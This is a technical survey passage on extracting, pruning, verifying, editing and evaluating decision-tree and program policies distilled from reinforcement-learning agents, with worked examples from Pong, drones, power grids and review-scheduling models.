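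Suppose B is 200, Δ is 10 and the floor is 160. The first cut must leave a return of at least 190. If the smaller tree earns 192, the next tree needs only 182, so small losses can add up to 40 before the floor stops them. If a cut appears to raise the return to 215, the next tree needs 190 rather than 205, so a lucky measurement doesn't block further pruning. This formula is safer to implement than the paper's pseudocode, which uses the smaller of R − Δ and the floor, so the return could keep falling below the floor.

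The published steps for a moon landing with continuous thrust include the following.

| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 121 | 136.8 | 157.8 |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves has 97% fewer leaves than the original and earns 30 points less. The teacher earned 262. The return doesn't fall steadily as the tree shrinks, and the tree with 121 leaves earns less than the one with 32. Some of the later cuts probably removed branches that were lowering the return. The differences between 31, 32 and 33 leaves may be mostly noise, so 206.4 probably slightly overstates the best tree's return.

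Across ten tasks, returns generally declined slowly as the tree shrank, then dropped sharply past a certain point. On most tasks, the method did better than limiting the tree's depth or removing branches where nearly all states had the same action. On the cart-pole task, its last step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without loss.

On two tasks, most of the loss in return occurred before pruning began. The half-cheetah's return fell from 8,898 to 5,023 when the tree replaced the network, and the walker's fell from 3,917 to 1,815. The test can't detect these losses because it compares each pruned tree with the unpruned tree, not with the network.

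The test is also less strict than the medical-trial test it is named after, which requires the whole confidence interval for the difference to stay within the margin. Ringer and Tokic compare only the average returns. If returns have a standard deviation of 100 and each tree runs for 100 episodes, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 14. A cut that truly lowers the average return by 15 points would then pass a 10-point margin about 36% of the time. To rule out a loss of more than 10 points with 95% confidence, each tree would need about 540 episodes, even if the two averages came out equal. Using the same random starting conditions for both trees would usually reduce that number. Pruning also repeats the test many times, which makes it more likely that a bad cut will pass, so the final tree needs to be checked on a fresh set of episodes.

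### Checking each cut exactly

If all the transition probabilities are known, a computer can calculate the return of each smaller tree exactly, without running any episodes. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) prunes trees this way. The program tries replacing each test at the bottom of the tree with a single action, calculates the value of every resulting tree, and keeps the one that loses the least value. It repeats this until any further cut would take the tree's value more than ε below that of the best possible policy. It always measures the loss from that optimum, so the losses from successive cuts can't add up to more than ε.

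In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding it south instead. An exact copy of the optimal policy needs a tree of 33 nodes. Leaving out states the robot never reaches, along with similar simplifications, reduces the tree to 21 nodes with no loss. Allowing the chance of success to fall by at most 0.001 reduces it to five nodes, and the rule becomes to go up to the top edge, right to the wall, and down.

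Kinská and colleagues tested the program on 38 standard problems and counted a tree as explainable if it had at most 15 nodes. They found such trees for 15 problems when they allowed no loss, 28 when they allowed a loss of one millionth, and 30 when they allowed a loss of 0.01. With the 0.01 loss, a single node was enough for 18 problems. The choices hardly matter in some of these, such as a protocol that reaches its goal with certainty whatever the scheduler does. An exact copy of that protocol's policy had taken 1,317 nodes.

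Pruning reduced the trees by 16% to 58% on average, depending on the settings. Leaving out irrelevant states before growing the tree had a larger effect; without this step, trees were more than twice as large on average. The exact check needs a complete model of the problem and a new calculation for each proposed cut, so Kinská and colleagues pruned only trees with fewer than 50 nodes.

### When the extra work pays off

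A rule that takes longer to build but less time to run pays for itself after a certain number of uses:

break-even uses = extra build time / time saved per use

By Zheng and colleagues' figures, programs written by Claude Opus 5 took 17.9 hours (64,440 seconds) longer to build than the PPO networks but saved 51 seconds on each full set of tests, so they make up the extra time after about 1,264 sets. Those written by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 8.3 hours longer and saved 59 seconds per set, so they make it up after about 506. The DeepSeek programs also scored slightly higher than the networks (0.686 against 0.656).

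These numbers are only illustrative, because the programs and the networks ran on different hardware. The Claude programs took 96 seconds. If the networks took 100 seconds on the same processor, the Claude programs would save 4 seconds and break even after 16,110 sets. If the networks took less than 96 seconds, the programs would be slower and never break even.

When a teacher already exists, the only extra work is extracting the rule. Suppose extraction takes five minutes and the rule saves 66 microseconds per decision, the difference that Ahmed and colleagues measured between their programs and a PPO network. The time saved then equals the extraction time after about 4.5 million decisions, or 25 hours of control at 50 decisions per second.

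Writing a program becomes worthwhile much sooner when it replaces a language model that chooses every action. GLM-5.3 took 9.4 hours to balance a pole for one episode but averaged 1.4 hours to write a program for a task, so the program saves time within the first episode. The comparison is closer in tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. The model produced 3.3 million tokens in that episode and 4.1 million while writing programs for all 27 tasks, but it read 0.2 million tokens in the episode and 385 million while writing the programs.

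Pruning mainly saves time for the people who read the tree. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves makes ten comparisons per decision and one with 32 leaves makes five, a negligible difference on most machines. But if an engineer needs half a minute to check each leaf, the larger tree takes eight and a half hours to review and the smaller one takes 16 minutes. Automatic pruning would be worthwhile even if it ran overnight, because the first review alone would save the engineer more than eight hours.

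## Proving, editing and interpreting the rule

Test episodes show how a rule behaves only from the starting states they include. A proof covers every starting state in a given range, and a computer can sometimes produce the proof, especially if the rule is a decision tree.

### Why a tree is easier to check than a network

Each leaf of an ordinary decision tree covers a box of states, and the tree takes the same action everywhere in that box. Anyone who knows the transition rules can therefore calculate the next states for a whole box at once.

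Suppose a robot starts between positions 2 and 4 on a track, and its decision tree tests only whether its position is below 3. If so, the robot moves right by 1, and otherwise it moves left by 1. A step from below 3 takes it to between 3 and 4, and a step from 3 or above takes it to between 2 and 3. The robot is therefore still between 2 and 4 after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step. These two calculations cover infinitely many starting positions and any number of steps.

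Larger problems need a solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying many conditions at once. If the transitions are linear, each step becomes a list of conditions such as "if the position is below 3, the next position is 1 higher". The person checking the tree writes out these conditions for every step and adds the condition that something goes wrong. Any numbers that satisfy all the conditions describe a failure, called a counterexample. If the solver shows that no such numbers exist, the rule is safe.

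Most neural networks also consist of linear pieces, but they have far more of them. Each unit is either on or off, so 64 units have up to 2⁶⁴ combinations. Most of these never occur, but a solver may have to rule out a great many. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explain that checking even a single decision of a network is NP-hard. Tools for checking single decisions are mature despite this, but tools that follow a network through a whole episode scale poorly. Long episodes are also difficult for trees, because 16 leaves can be combined into over a trillion ten-step sequences, though most of these can't occur.

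Bastani and colleagues compared how long it takes to check single decisions by a tree and a neural network in Atari Pong, where they had no model of the transitions. They calculated how far the seven inputs could shift before the policy changed its action. For a tree, this is the distance to the nearest box with a different action. Checking their 769-node VIPER tree took just under three seconds per state. For a neural network with the same inputs, a network checker took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same five states and didn't finish the fifth within an hour. Network checkers have improved since 2018, so the gap may be smaller now.

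### A proof for toy Pong

The 31-node tree never lost a test game of toy Pong, a version with a wall in place of the opponent. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree could never lose.

The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, with a paddle 8 units long at the bottom. The ball keeps its speed when it bounces, and it moves up or down by between 1 and 2 units per step. The goal is to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. This is enough time because the ball needs at most 20 steps to fall and 20 to rise again. If the claim is true, it applies again each time the ball returns, so the game never ends. A condition that holds again after each cycle is an *invariant*, and it reduces a question about endless play to one about 40 steps. The check can be simplified further, because a ball that has started to rise will certainly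 reach the upper half.

The solver found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Such a case can easily be absent from test games. Even 50 games without a loss would be compatible with a rule that loses about one game in 17.

Bastani and colleagues studied the counterexample and found two repairs. The tree was choosing a clearly bad action in one part of the state space, so the first repair added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer one. The second lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either repair, the solver found no more counterexamples, which proves that the tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds. Lengthening the paddle changes the game rather than the policy, so only someone who controls the equipment can use that repair.

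The teacher network did not fail in this situation, so the fault came from the extraction. But Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network failed in others.

### Balancing a pole, with approximations

The proofs for the pole on a cart are weaker. The equations of motion aren't linear, so Bastani and colleagues replaced them with a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. They then proved that a three-node tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps, or a fifth of a second.

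They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles upright. The network and its extracted tree both earned the maximum return, but the reward only requires that the pole doesn't fall, and neither was stable. So they used a different teacher, a classical controller calculated from the equations of motion, and extracted from it a tree with a linear formula in each leaf.

The stability proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and always decreasing while the controller runs, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The proof shows that the pole settles if all four measurements start within 0.03 of zero. It uses a polynomial approximation of the equations, so it is not quite a proof about the real system.

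*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) extends such checks to longer episodes. Its program follows boxes of states from step to step, as in the robot example, and drops any box that lies inside another with the same action. The boxes cover all the reachable states but may be slightly too large and include some unreachable ones. A "safe" verdict is therefore always a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm.

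They tested trees trained directly with reinforcement learning, but the method works on any tree whose tests each use a single input, including extracted trees. On the pole task, the program couldn't prove that any tree with near-maximal return was safe for the full 200 steps, and it could prove one of them safe for only 27. Some of these trees may still be safe for all 200 steps, but their high returns don't show that they are.

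Bastani and colleagues suggested automatic repair as future work in 2018, and VESPA does it using the counterexamples. It traces each suspect box ten steps back and starts half of the new training episodes from there, so the tree is trained on the situations that lead to the box. This raised the average number of provably safe steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Without counterexamples, the same training needed ten rounds to match what VESPA achieved in two. In 53 of 60 runs on a task where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, König and colleagues turned a failing tree into one that provably gets the car to the top within 200 steps from every permitted starting position.

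### Checking a team of drones

The trees in these proofs are small, and the transition rules are simple. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) attempts a larger problem, in which five simulated drones exchange messages while searching for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. It converts each drone's neural controller into a decision tree by plain copying.

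At depth 15, each tree has about 1,800 internal nodes and chooses the same action as the network in 97.9% of held-out decisions. Agreement is 91.2% at depth 10 and 98.3% at depth 20. The inputs matter more than the last few levels. Trees of depth 15 reached 78.2% when given just the 14 numbers that the drones observe directly, and adding 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised this to 97.9%.

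A model checker, a program that calculates the probability of an event from a model of the system, then tested the trees against 18 requirements. The trees met 16, including all five safety requirements. The table compares some of the results with simulations of the original networks.

| Event within 200 steps | Requirement | Trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
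| A drone leaves the permitted area | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| They catch at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| They catch a target together | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| They catch all three targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The trees do slightly worse than the networks on every line, and the gap is largest for catching all three targets. The networks miss that requirement too, so extraction isn't the only reason for the failure. The study also reports a 73.8% task success rate for the networks, which is hard to reconcile with 48.2% if success means catching all three targets.

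These results are calculations from an estimated model, not proofs like the one in the Pong example. The model replaces the behaviour of neighbouring drones with statistics from 1,000 simulated episodes, and it adds random actions to the trees to imitate their uncertainty. Farooq and Iqbal say that their figures are not guaranteed upper limits. They calculate the collision figure by adding up the probabilities for each pair of drones, and they put the possible error at 0.08 percentage points per pair. For a team of seven, which has 21 pairs, the errors could add up to 1.68 points, so the paper can't be right to conclude that the total would still be well below 1%. However, simulation gave 0.38% for that team, so the drones probably do meet the requirement.

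Nobody could read trees of this size in full. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes by tracing the paths that lead to collision-prone leaves. This would help explain a particular danger, but it wouldn't show the auditor what the drone does elsewhere. The model checker examines the whole tree, so a tree that is too large to read can still be checked, though only against requirements that somebody has thought to write down.

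### Editing extracted programs

A person who can read the rule may notice a fault that nobody thought to test for and be able to correct it by hand. Kohler and colleagues edited programs that INTERPRETER had extracted from neural teachers for three Atari games.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, and the manual gives rescuing divers as the aim. But the reward comes from shooting enemies, so both the network and the extracted program fight sharks and don't bring the divers they have collected to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the start of the 32-node program:

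```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The submarine then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, compared with 18.6% before. The teacher had learned the reward correctly, but the reward didn't match what people wanted, so copying the teacher more faithfully could not have fixed the problem. The new line also comes before all the others, so it overrides the tests that respond to sharks. Anyone who edits a rule should run it again and repeat any proofs about it.

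The fault in Pong was harder to see from the score. The extracted program has six tests, one of which uses the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the height of the ball. This hardly matters in the normal game, because the two heights have a correlation of 99.9%. But many learned policies fail in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in that test. The program then played the normal game as well as before and no longer did worse against the motionless opponent. Earlier researchers had dealt with the same fault by hiding the opponent and training a new network.

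In Tennis, no single program of up to 64 nodes matched the teacher. Kohler and colleagues extracted one 32-node program for each side of the net and added a test that chooses between them. The combination did better than a single 64-node program. The edit added structure that the fitting algorithm had not found.

Edits like these require a short program with meaningful names. Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate four kinds of Pong policy, and INTERPRETER's program came first for how well people could understand and trust it. These ratings are opinions, and the study didn't test whether the participants could find a fault.

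### Does a fact about the rule hold for the teacher?

It is tempting to treat a proof about the tree as a proof about the network it came from. Farooq and Iqbal give a limit on how far this can go wrong. Imagine running the tree and the network side by side from the same start. Until they choose different actions they pass through the same states, so the network can only have a collision that the tree avoids if the two have disagreed at some point. If they disagree in a share ε of decisions and an episode has H steps, the chance of any disagreement is at most H × ε, so

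P(collision with network) ≤ P(collision with tree) + H × ε

For the drones, this is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 420%, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 100%. To keep the limit below 1%, the tree could disagree with the network at most once in about 29,000 decisions. Even a perfect match on the study's 20,000 test decisions would not have been enough evidence of a disagreement rate that low.

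The simulations are more reassuring because of where the disagreements occur. About 68% occur where a drone has at least three neighbours in range, and these mainly affect how well the drones catch targets. Only 7% occur within two cells of another drone, where they affect collisions. This evidence comes from typical episodes, and Farooq and Iqbal warn that it may not hold if the drones start in unusual positions.

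*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives an example of how badly a high rate of agreement can mislead. A simulated taxi must complete two jobs and never carry a passenger with fewer than four units of fuel. One small network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states but met the requirement with probability one, because its mistakes were in states that didn't affect the outcome. After a repair that used a list of correct actions, the network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but met the requirement with probability zero, evidently because the remaining mistakes were on the taxi's route. Fidelity can mislead in the same way, although it measures agreement with a teacher rather than with optimal actions.

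Fidelity and performance can diverge in larger problems too. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, studied battles in the game StarCraft II. In a battle of two weak units against a strong one, VIPER's tree gave a consistent explanation of only about 40% of the teacher's decisions. They argue that VIPER optimizes for reward, so it does not preserve agreement with the teacher where agreement adds little reward.

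The method adds a penalty to the reward when the tree's action probabilities differ from the teacher's. In practice, it keeps a new version of the tree only if that version improves on this combined score, and it stores the ten best versions. The table shows the results for battles with three or eight marines on each side.

| Rule | Agreement, 3 marines | Wins, 3 marines | Agreement, 8 marines | Wins, 8 marines |
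|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Fidelity-focused tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Fidelity-focused nearest neighbours | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Fidelity-focused support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

In the smaller battle, the DAgger and VIPER trees win equally often, but their agreement with the teacher differs by almost six points. In the larger battle, the five rules' agreement rates are within three points of each other, while their win rates range from 0.7% to 78.8%. The penalty clearly helps with three marines but hardly at all with eight. The rules that win most of the larger battles are also not short, since the nearest-neighbour method looks up similar recorded states and a support vector machine depends on a set of stored examples.

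Even the best tree in the table disagrees with its teacher on about one decision in nine. An explanation taken from the tree is wrong for those decisions. It may also be wrong for the others, because two policies can choose the same action for different reasons.

In the Pong program, for example, a test on the opponent's height and a test on the ball's height divide the states recorded from ordinary games in almost the same way. Which one the fitting algorithm chooses may depend on the rounding of a few data points. The two resulting programs would earn the same return and match the network's actions equally often, but readers would draw different conclusions about whether the network relies on the opponent or the ball. Finding out which is true requires running the network itself in a game where the two heights are no longer correlated, such as the one with the motionless opponent.

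### Turning the tree into words

Plain-language explanations make this problem harder to notice. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first extract a tree with DAgger. To explain a decision, they follow the tree from its first test to the leaf, then give a language model this path and a description of the task.

The main test was a search-and-rescue game in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Sometimes one action fits two strategies. For example, an engineer who walks east may be heading for visible rubble or for an unexplored room. The path can distinguish the two, because it includes tests about rubble in the first case and only tests about rooms in the second. When the engineer was exploring and the situation was ambiguous, GPT-4 named the right strategy in 90% of cases with the path and in none without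 it. Without the path, it defaulted to the explanation that the engineer was going for the rubble. Even with the path, it identified the engineer's specific goal only 35% of the time.

In a study with 29 participants, the odds of correctly predicting the agent's next move were about four times as high with these explanations as with none. Participants did about as well with these explanations as with ones written by a human expert. But they couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts. They also found explanations based on raw records about as helpful as those based on the tree, although the raw records led to much worse predictions. Some preferred an explanation they admitted didn't fit the agent's strategy, because it would have made sense for some other agent.

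The agents in these tests followed hand-written strategies, so Zhang and colleagues could check the explanations against them. That is usually impossible when the teacher is a neural network. They acknowledge that their explanations may not represent the agent's actual decision process, but argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful, like the guesses people make about each other's reasons. That is a fair standard for someone who has to work alongside a robot and predict its next move, but it isn't enough for an investigator who needs to know why the robot hit somebody.

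### Running the rule instead

If the extracted tree makes the decisions in place of the learned policy, a proof about the tree applies to the policy in use, and editing the tree changes those decisions.

A simple rule can perform worse than the learned policy it came from. The loss is small for the drones, where the trees catch all three targets 4.4 percentage points less often. It is far too large for the battles with eight marines, where the best tree wins 24% of the time. Liu and colleagues say their extracted policies can't entirely replace the networks.

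There are several ways to verify decisions while still running the original network, each with limits. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a network exactly into a soft decision tree, whose tests combine several inputs. Because the two are equivalent, engineers can verify the tree and run the network. In earlier conversions of this kind, the tree could grow exponentially with the width of the network. If the problem has a modest number of states, a model checker can instead compute the network's action in every reachable state, so no tree is needed. Gross did this in models with up to about 16,500 states. A third option is to run the network with a separate safety check that rejects dangerous actions. According to Marzari and colleagues, this has been shown to work mainly in small problems with discrete states and actions.

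Running the rule also leaves some risks. The trees for Atari Pong received the ball's position as a number, so a proof about such a tree would not cover the software that finds the ball on the screen. A proof also covers only the task in the model. Gross took six networks that completed two taxi jobs with certainty and checked them, unchanged, on a version with three jobs. Four completed the third job with certainty, and the other two never did.

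## Measuring how much of the learned value survives

The value-retained formula measures how much return is lost when a rule replaces the teacher, but only if the returns of the rule, the teacher and the baseline each come from running that policy in its own episodes.

### Running the policies

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) measures performance and fidelity separately for a tree that controls a balancing task. Performance is the share of test episodes in which the tree keeps the system balanced for all 1,000 steps, along with its average return over 50 episodes. Fidelity is how closely the tree's torques match the teacher's.

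The test episodes should also start from conditions that were not used to build the rule. In the power-grid study, Dmitruka and Freivalds set aside 200 of their 1,004 supply-and-demand scenarios, each up to three weeks long, and ran every policy on 100 of those 200. The last column shows the value the tree retains, with the agent that never switches anything as the baseline.

| Outcome | Never switching | Teacher | Tree | Value retained |
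|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 1,821.5 | 4,529.9 | 5,584.0 | 139% |
| Median return | 1,238.2 | 5,321.5 | 7,109.9 | 144% |
| Lowest return | −9.0 | 589.9 | 595.7 | 101% |
| Episodes that last one week | 26 | 72 | 85 | 128% |
| Episodes that last three weeks | 3 | 37 | 59 | 165% |

The tree beats its half-trained teacher on every outcome, but the score depends heavily on which outcome is used, so evaluators should choose it before they see the results. The tree also briefly loaded one power line to over 120% of its limit in an episode that it completed. None of these figures shows that overload, so an operator who worries about overloads has to count them separately.

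Much of the variation in returns comes from the scenarios. If a rule earns 95 on an easy day and 15 on a hard one, while the teacher earns 100 and 20, each policy's return varies by 80, but the difference between the policies is 5 on both days. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends running both policies with the same random seeds and calculating a confidence interval for the difference. This takes fewer episodes than comparing two separate averages, and the interval shows how large the difference is.

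### Giving the baseline a fair chance

Let L be the return that the rule loses compared with the teacher, and G the teacher's gain over the baseline. Then

value retained = 1 − L / G

The baseline affects only G. A weak baseline makes G large, so almost any loss looks small.

Researchers can easily create a weak baseline by accident, because they spend months tuning their own method and may run the alternative with its default settings. Patterson and colleagues show this with deep Q-learning on the moon-landing task. With settings tuned for another task, deep Q-learning did much worse than a supposedly new method that was itself just a simple form of deep Q-learning. It did far better after they retuned it.

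They also repeated a well-known comparison on the half-cheetah, in which the learning method SAC had clearly beaten an older one, DDPG. With better settings, DDPG did much better than the original paper had reported. It matched SAC and probably beat it when neither method began with a phase of random actions.

Patterson and colleagues advise spending extra effort on the baseline, even if this might give it a small advantage. They also suggest adding a random policy and an "oracle", which has information the learned policy lacks, to show whether a score is good in absolute terms.

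### One expert review per period

Every return in Heydari's review model can be calculated exactly, so the effect of the baseline is easy to see. Four cases arrive in each of 30 periods, and a case succeeds only if the output is correct at all three workflow stages. An AI produces each output, with an error probability that starts at 0.40 and can fall to 0.25 and then 0.10. Each stage has a specialist who corrects an AI error with probability 0.40 at first, and later 0.65 or 0.90.

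The organisation can review one stage of one case per period. The review may correct that case, and it gives the specialist a 25% chance of moving up a level. If it does correct an error, the AI at that stage has an 80% chance of moving up too. Let a be an AI's accuracy, e its error probability and h the specialist's chance of correcting an error. The expected net output of a period with a review at stage 1 is

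4 × a₁a₂a₃ + e₁h₁ × a₂a₃ − 1/12

The last term accounts for the specialist's time, measured in completed workflows. At the start, the organisation completes 4 × 0.6³ = 0.864 workflows per period without a review. A review adds 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.058 workflows but takes specialist time equivalent to 0.083, so the first review results in a net loss of about 0.026. Reviews are worthwhile only because of learning, which can eventually raise output to 4 × 0.9³ = 2.916 workflows per period.

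Heydari calculated the best adaptive policy by dynamic programming, with a discount factor of 0.97, and then read this rule off it:

1. Review the stage with the least accurate AI.
2. If stages tie, choose the one with the most capable specialist.
3. Stop reviewing once every AI has reached its top level. In the final period, review only if the expected correction is worth more than the review costs, and choose the stage where it is worth most.

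The second line makes sense because the AI learns only from successful corrections. When the AI is at its lowest level, a review improves it with probability 0.128 (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8) if the specialist is a beginner and 0.288 if the specialist is at the top level.

The table compares the rule with policies that ignore what people and AIs have learned so far. The "best calendar" is the best sequence of reviews that someone who knew all the learning probabilities could fix in advance. Heydari doesn't report the value of never reviewing, but it follows from the model, where 0.864 workflows per period add up to 17.251 after discounting. Each of the last three columns gives the share of the best policy's gain that a policy captures, measured from a different baseline.

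| Policy | Discounted net output | Baseline: never review | Baseline: random stage | Baseline: best calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random stage | 26.297 | 76.0% | 0% | −12.8% |
| Fixed rotation | 26.595 | 78.5% | 10.4% | −1.0% |
| Best calendar | 26.621 | 78.7% | 11.4% | 0% |
| Priority rule | 29.151 | 99.9997% | 99.9986% | 99.9984% |
| Best adaptive policy | 29.151 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Picking a stage at random would seem to capture three quarters of the value if the baseline were never to review, but its share is negative against the best calendar because it does worse than that calendar. The priority rule's score hardly changes with the baseline because the rule loses only 0.00004 workflows, far less than any of the gains. The choice of baseline matters most for rules that lose a noticeable amount.

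Heydari reports the rule's share as 99.998%, measured against the calendar. No organisation would start out with this calendar, so a fixed rotation represents current practice more realistically, but the calendar isolates the value of responding to events. For example, with 20 periods remaining, stages B and C could still be at their starting levels while stage A has a specialist at the top level. The best policy then reviews A if its AI is still at 60% accuracy but moves on to B or C if that AI has reached 75%, whereas a calendar has to choose the same stage in both cases.

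Another of Heydari's models shows why this comparison is needed. In each of 30 cases, a person can either use an AI's answer or attempt the case first, which takes effort but teaches the person to handle cases that the AI gets wrong. The best adaptive policy earns 0.351 more than one that considers only the next case. Always attempting the case first achieves 98% of that gain (0.343) without observing anything, so nearly all the value comes from planning ahead rather than from responding to the person's progress.

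With five stages instead of three, the best adaptive policy produces 15.067 and the priority rule 15.066, compared with 11.965 for the best calendar. The rule retains 99.987% of the best policy's gain over the calendar. Heydari checked these values by simulating 200,000 complete histories. Each simulated average had a standard error of about 0.011, while the rule's true loss is 0.0004, so two independent simulations of this size could not have distinguished the rule from the best policy. Heydari used the same random events for different policies. Independent runs would have needed nearly 60% more histories to estimate the difference between the best policy and random assignment with the same precision.

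These percentages are unusually high, but the teacher was an exact solution and a person extracted the rule from it by hand, so the results don't show how well an algorithm would extract a rule from an imperfect neural network.

### A large share of a small gain

A rule can retain nearly all of a learned policy's gain even when that gain is too small to matter. When Heydari switched off the AIs' learning in the three-stage model, the best adaptive policy's advantage over the best calendar fell from 2.529 workflows to 0.0000145. A rule that retained 100% of that advantage would complete about one more workflow than the calendar in 69,000 runs of 30 periods.

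In a less extreme version, each stage's output counts separately, so one bad stage no longer ruins a case. Responding to progress is then worth less.

| Policy | Net output | Baseline: random stage | Baseline: best calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random stage | 162.941 | 0% | −14.7% |
| Best calendar | 163.526 | 12.8% | 0% |
| Reserved dates that a stage may decline | 163.896 | 21.0% | 9.3% |
| Score calculated separately by each stage | 167.448 | 98.9% | 98.7% |
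| Best adaptive policy | 167.499 | 100% | 100% |

The scoring rule retains 98.7% of the learned policy's gain over the calendar, but that gain is only 2.4% of output. For an organisation deciding whether to track everyone's skills, the 2.4% is the first figure to consider. Changing the baseline from random assignment to the calendar lowers a weaker rule's score on the reserved dates from 21% to 9%.

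Percentage gains in output can overstate a policy's advantage when the baseline is low. Going from three stages to five raises the best policy's advantage over random assignment from 10.85% to 30.08%. Measured in workflows, the advantage grows only from 2.854 to 3.484. Much of the increase in the percentage comes from lower output under random assignment, because a case that needs five correct outputs fails more often than one that needs three.

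### Competing platforms

Heydari also describes a case with a learned teacher, from a study written with Qingtao Cao and Qiliang Chen. Two online platforms compete for customers. One uses reinforcement learning to choose which customer segments to target with its recommendations, and the other follows a fixed recommendation policy. The first platform's choices change market shares, which affect how customers respond later.

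The researchers found that the learned policy behaved differently depending on whether its platform started ahead or behind, and they built this difference into an existing heuristic. Under the improved heuristic, a platform that starts behind commits to a mix of strategies that favours exploration, and one that starts ahead follows a procedure based on market rankings. The learned policy led its rival by 28.5 percentage points of market share, and the improved heuristic led by 23.2 points. Heydari reports that the heuristic retained 81.5% of the lead. All of these results come from Heydari's account of the study's 2026 revision, not from the 2025 working paper.

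The 81.5% is a ratio of two leads, so its implicit baseline is a platform with no lead. The natural baseline for judging what the learned policy contributed would be the original heuristic's lead, which Heydari doesn't give. If that lead had been 18 points, for example, the improved heuristic would have captured 5.2 of the 10.5 points still available, or about half.

The heuristic was more robust than the learned policy when the researchers added noise to the observed market shares, probably because it depends on rankings, which small errors in market share often leave unchanged. Decision trees fitted directly to the learned policy's choices performed poorly when used to run the platform. The account gives no figures for either result, so the size of the differences is unclear. The learned policy faced only opponents that never adapted, and a real competitor might learn to exploit a fixed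 heuristic.

### Noisy readings

Tests with noise should alter only what the policy observes, not the true state or the scoring. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) tests an extracted rule this way. The rule, which controls the flow around a cylinder using a single sensor, received noisy readings but was scored on the true lift and drag. Across the same eight starting conditions at every noise level, it kept its gain with noise of up to 59% of the signal's natural scale.

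The priority rule for reviews has not been tested this way, and it assumes that the organisation knows every AI's accuracy exactly. In practice, the organisation would have to estimate accuracy from checked outputs. Suppose one AI is 60% accurate and another 75%, and the organisation checks 20 outputs from each. If it settled ties by tossing a coin, it would misidentify the less accurate AI about one time in six. Checking 20 outputs also means checking everything a stage produces in five periods, and the AIs may improve in that time. The loss from such mistakes could be small, because the other stage usually needs reviews too, but only a simulation with estimated accuracies would show whether it is.

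The teacher and the baseline need to be tested under the same noise as the rule. A baseline that follows a fixed calendar uses no observations, so noise doesn't affect it. With enough noise, it could outperform both the teacher and the rule.

### Changed conditions

A rule's constants may suit only the conditions they were chosen for. The priority rule stops once every AI reaches its top level, because even the best specialist then adds only 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.073 workflows per review, less than the cost of 0.083. If the cost were halved, stopping would lose about 0.031 workflows in every remaining period with such a specialist. Heydari recalculated the best policy's gain for the lower cost, but not the priority rule's.

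Heydari tested two other adaptive policies outside the models that produced them, applying both unchanged to the version where each stage's output counts separately. One came from a model in which all specialists shared a single AI, and it did 0.32% worse there than a calendar from the same model. The other came from a model in which an AI needed two corrections before it could improve, and it did 4.17% better than its calendar. A policy that responds to the state can therefore do worse than a fixed schedule if the policy was designed for a different problem.

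Comparisons can exaggerate the advantage that short programs are often expected to have over neural networks in new conditions. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) re-examined an experiment with a car-racing simulator. Programs extracted from a neural teacher had finished laps on unfamiliar tracks, while neural policies crashed. But the neural policies drove faster, lapping one training track in 54 seconds, compared with 61 for the programs.

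Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that speed was the problem, so they trained new networks with half the reward for forward speed. On the first training track, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete a lap, with an average time of 77 seconds. About three quarters of those 13 also completed one unfamiliar track, and 69% completed another. On a second training track, only four of 15 networks learned to finish, but all four also completed both of the unfamiliar tracks paired with it. Much of the programs' apparent advantage therefore came from cautious driving, although training the slower networks often failed.

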